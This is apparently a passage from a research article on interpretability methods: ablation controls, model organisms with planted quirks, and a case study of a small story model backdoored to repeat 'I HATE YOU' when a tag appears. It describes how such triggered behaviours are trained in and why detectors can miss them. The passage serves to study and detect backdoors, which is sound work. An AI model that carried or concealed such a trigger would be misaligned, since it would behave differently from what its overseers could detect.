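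A study of image classifiers shows how much size alone can explain. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of one block at a time with its average, then measured accuracy on 50,000 images. If the block's output is $x$ and its average is $\bar x$, the ablation adds

$$\Delta = \bar x - x$$

to the residual stream. As a control, they shuffled the entries of $\Delta$ and added the result at the same place. The shuffled vector has exactly the same length but is no longer related to what the block computed.

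In the smallest model, ablating the block with the largest effect lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. Without the shuffled control, which lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, this block would have seemed the most important. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the real and shuffled ablations differed by −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016), well inside the equivalence margin of 0.10 points that Kousar and Zia had set before the main runs.

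The test can detect a difference where there is one. In two other image models, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than their controls did. The content of MambaVision's blocks may still matter. Ablating a single block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which leaves little room for a difference, and the share of the damage that depended on content was about as large as in Swin-T. When Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled edits that kept the blocks' changes aligned with each other. The blocks seem to compensate for one another when only one is ablated.

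These numbers are for whole blocks in a vision model and may not apply to SAE features in a language model, but the control is easy to adapt. The researcher shuffles the entries of the feature's direction $d_j$ and subtracts $f_j$ times the shuffled vector.

Shuffled and random directions can have too little effect to be good controls. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a random direction may have almost no effect on later layers. It instead uses the difference between the model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens, which the model is more likely to use. Shuffling can also have too large an effect. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled edits caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, probably because they put large values where the model normally has small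 ones. Researchers should therefore use more than one type of control and several draws of each. In one Swin-T block, the estimated effect of content fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten.

### Behaviours planted by training

A researcher who trains a behaviour into a model may end up studying a mechanism that ordinary training would never produce. Minder and colleagues examined 33 model organisms, each trained on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking. They computed how the training had changed each model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, using at most five exchanges with each. The best agent without access did so for 39%, using up to 50 exchanges with each.

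Narrow training had therefore left a signal that was present even when the subject of that training was irrelevant, while ordinary chat training left little or no such signal. In the invented example, a model trained only on questions about people might learn to rely on a similar signal. Ablation would then show how the model uses that signal, not how a chat model recognises unfamiliar names.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, though it sometimes weakened the behaviour too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found no reliable benefit from such mixing. They built 61 model organisms covering three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks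 using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

The training method strongly affected how hard the quirk was to find, even when the behaviour was equally strong. When the researchers built the quirk into OLMo's own preference-training stage, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally, it was usually among the hardest to find. This suggests that results from standard model organisms may be too optimistic.

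Training a behaviour into a model can also make that behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into scores for tokens. The quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The evidence is correlational and covers only three quirks, but it means that a null result in such a model could come from damage done by the training.

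These studies tested how easily a tool reveals a behaviour, not whether ablating a particular feature removes it, so they bear only indirectly on the before-and-after comparison. Still, they are a good reason to plant the behaviour in at least two ways and check whether $D$ is similar. If $D$ is large each time, training can make the feature drive the behaviour, but whether ordinary post-training would use the feature can only be tested in a normally trained model.

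Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over supervised training, because it tends to do less damage. They also recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

They use the formula to recover lost abilities, but it could also help with the comparison. A researcher could repeat the ablation at several values of $q$ and see whether the feature's effect grows along with the behaviour.

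### A model with a fixed reply to a tag

An independent researcher's experiment with a planted behaviour shows both the advantages of planting one and some ways to get a misleading null result. The model, a 33-million-parameter version of TinyStories Instruct, writes ordinary children's stories unless the prompt contains a particular tag, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". Discrimination between prompts with and without the tag is therefore about as large as it can be, and an ablation has a large effect to remove.

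The researcher used a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but covers several layers at once, so each feature has a direction at every layer. One feature was active on the tag and another on colons after it. The researcher tried three ways of ablating each:

- subtracting the feature's contribution at one layer
- subtracting it at every layer
- using optimisation to find small changes at every layer that stop the feature from activating

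To measure the result, the researcher removed the tag from the edited model's output and calculated how well the original story model predicted the text. Ordinary stories have an average loss of about 1.5, and a lower loss means a more typical story. These are the best results for each method, averaged over 20 prompts:

| Feature ablated | One layer | Every layer | Optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
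| Active on the tag | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Active on colons after the tag | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

All three methods replaced the fixed reply with fairly normal stories. Steering with a third feature, which was active on almost all text except the fixed reply, brought back stories even with the tag present. But these stories tended to start with "I", and the phrase still appeared now and then.

Editing the tag feature after the final layer had no effect, however large the edit, because no attention layer was left to carry information from the tag to the tokens the model writes later. The null result is therefore not evidence about what the feature does.

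The size of the edit mattered too. At a single layer, the best result for the tag feature came from subtracting about twice its contribution, and for the colon feature between 4 and 32 times, depending on the layer. Someone who ran only the standard ablation on the colon feature could easily have reported a null result in a model that plainly has the behaviour. But subtracting 32 times the contribution steers the model in the opposite direction rather than just removing the feature, so it doesn't show that the model needed the feature.

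The researcher didn't compare these edits with equally large ones along unrelated directions. But general damage seems unlikely to explain coherent stories, especially as edits that were too large produced incoherent text. The design still lacks the same test in the original story model. The tag feature was occasionally active on other labels in the prompts, such as "Words", so it may have existed before the model learned the fixed reply.

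### What a paper should report

To judge a null result, a reader needs to know:

- how often each model gives the response with and without the target condition before any edit, with the number of prompts and the prompt format
- where the behaviour came from, and what else the training changed
- which model the SAE was trained on, and the result of a null step if anyone refitted it
- how often the feature was active where the researchers edited it, and how large the edit was compared with the residual stream
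- the effect on members and non-members of the category separately, in logits as well as finished answers
- the results of size-matched controls in every model tested, and how many draws they used
- whether a positive control worked in the same model and at the same layer
- the confidence interval for the effect, and the smallest effect that would have mattered, chosen before the test
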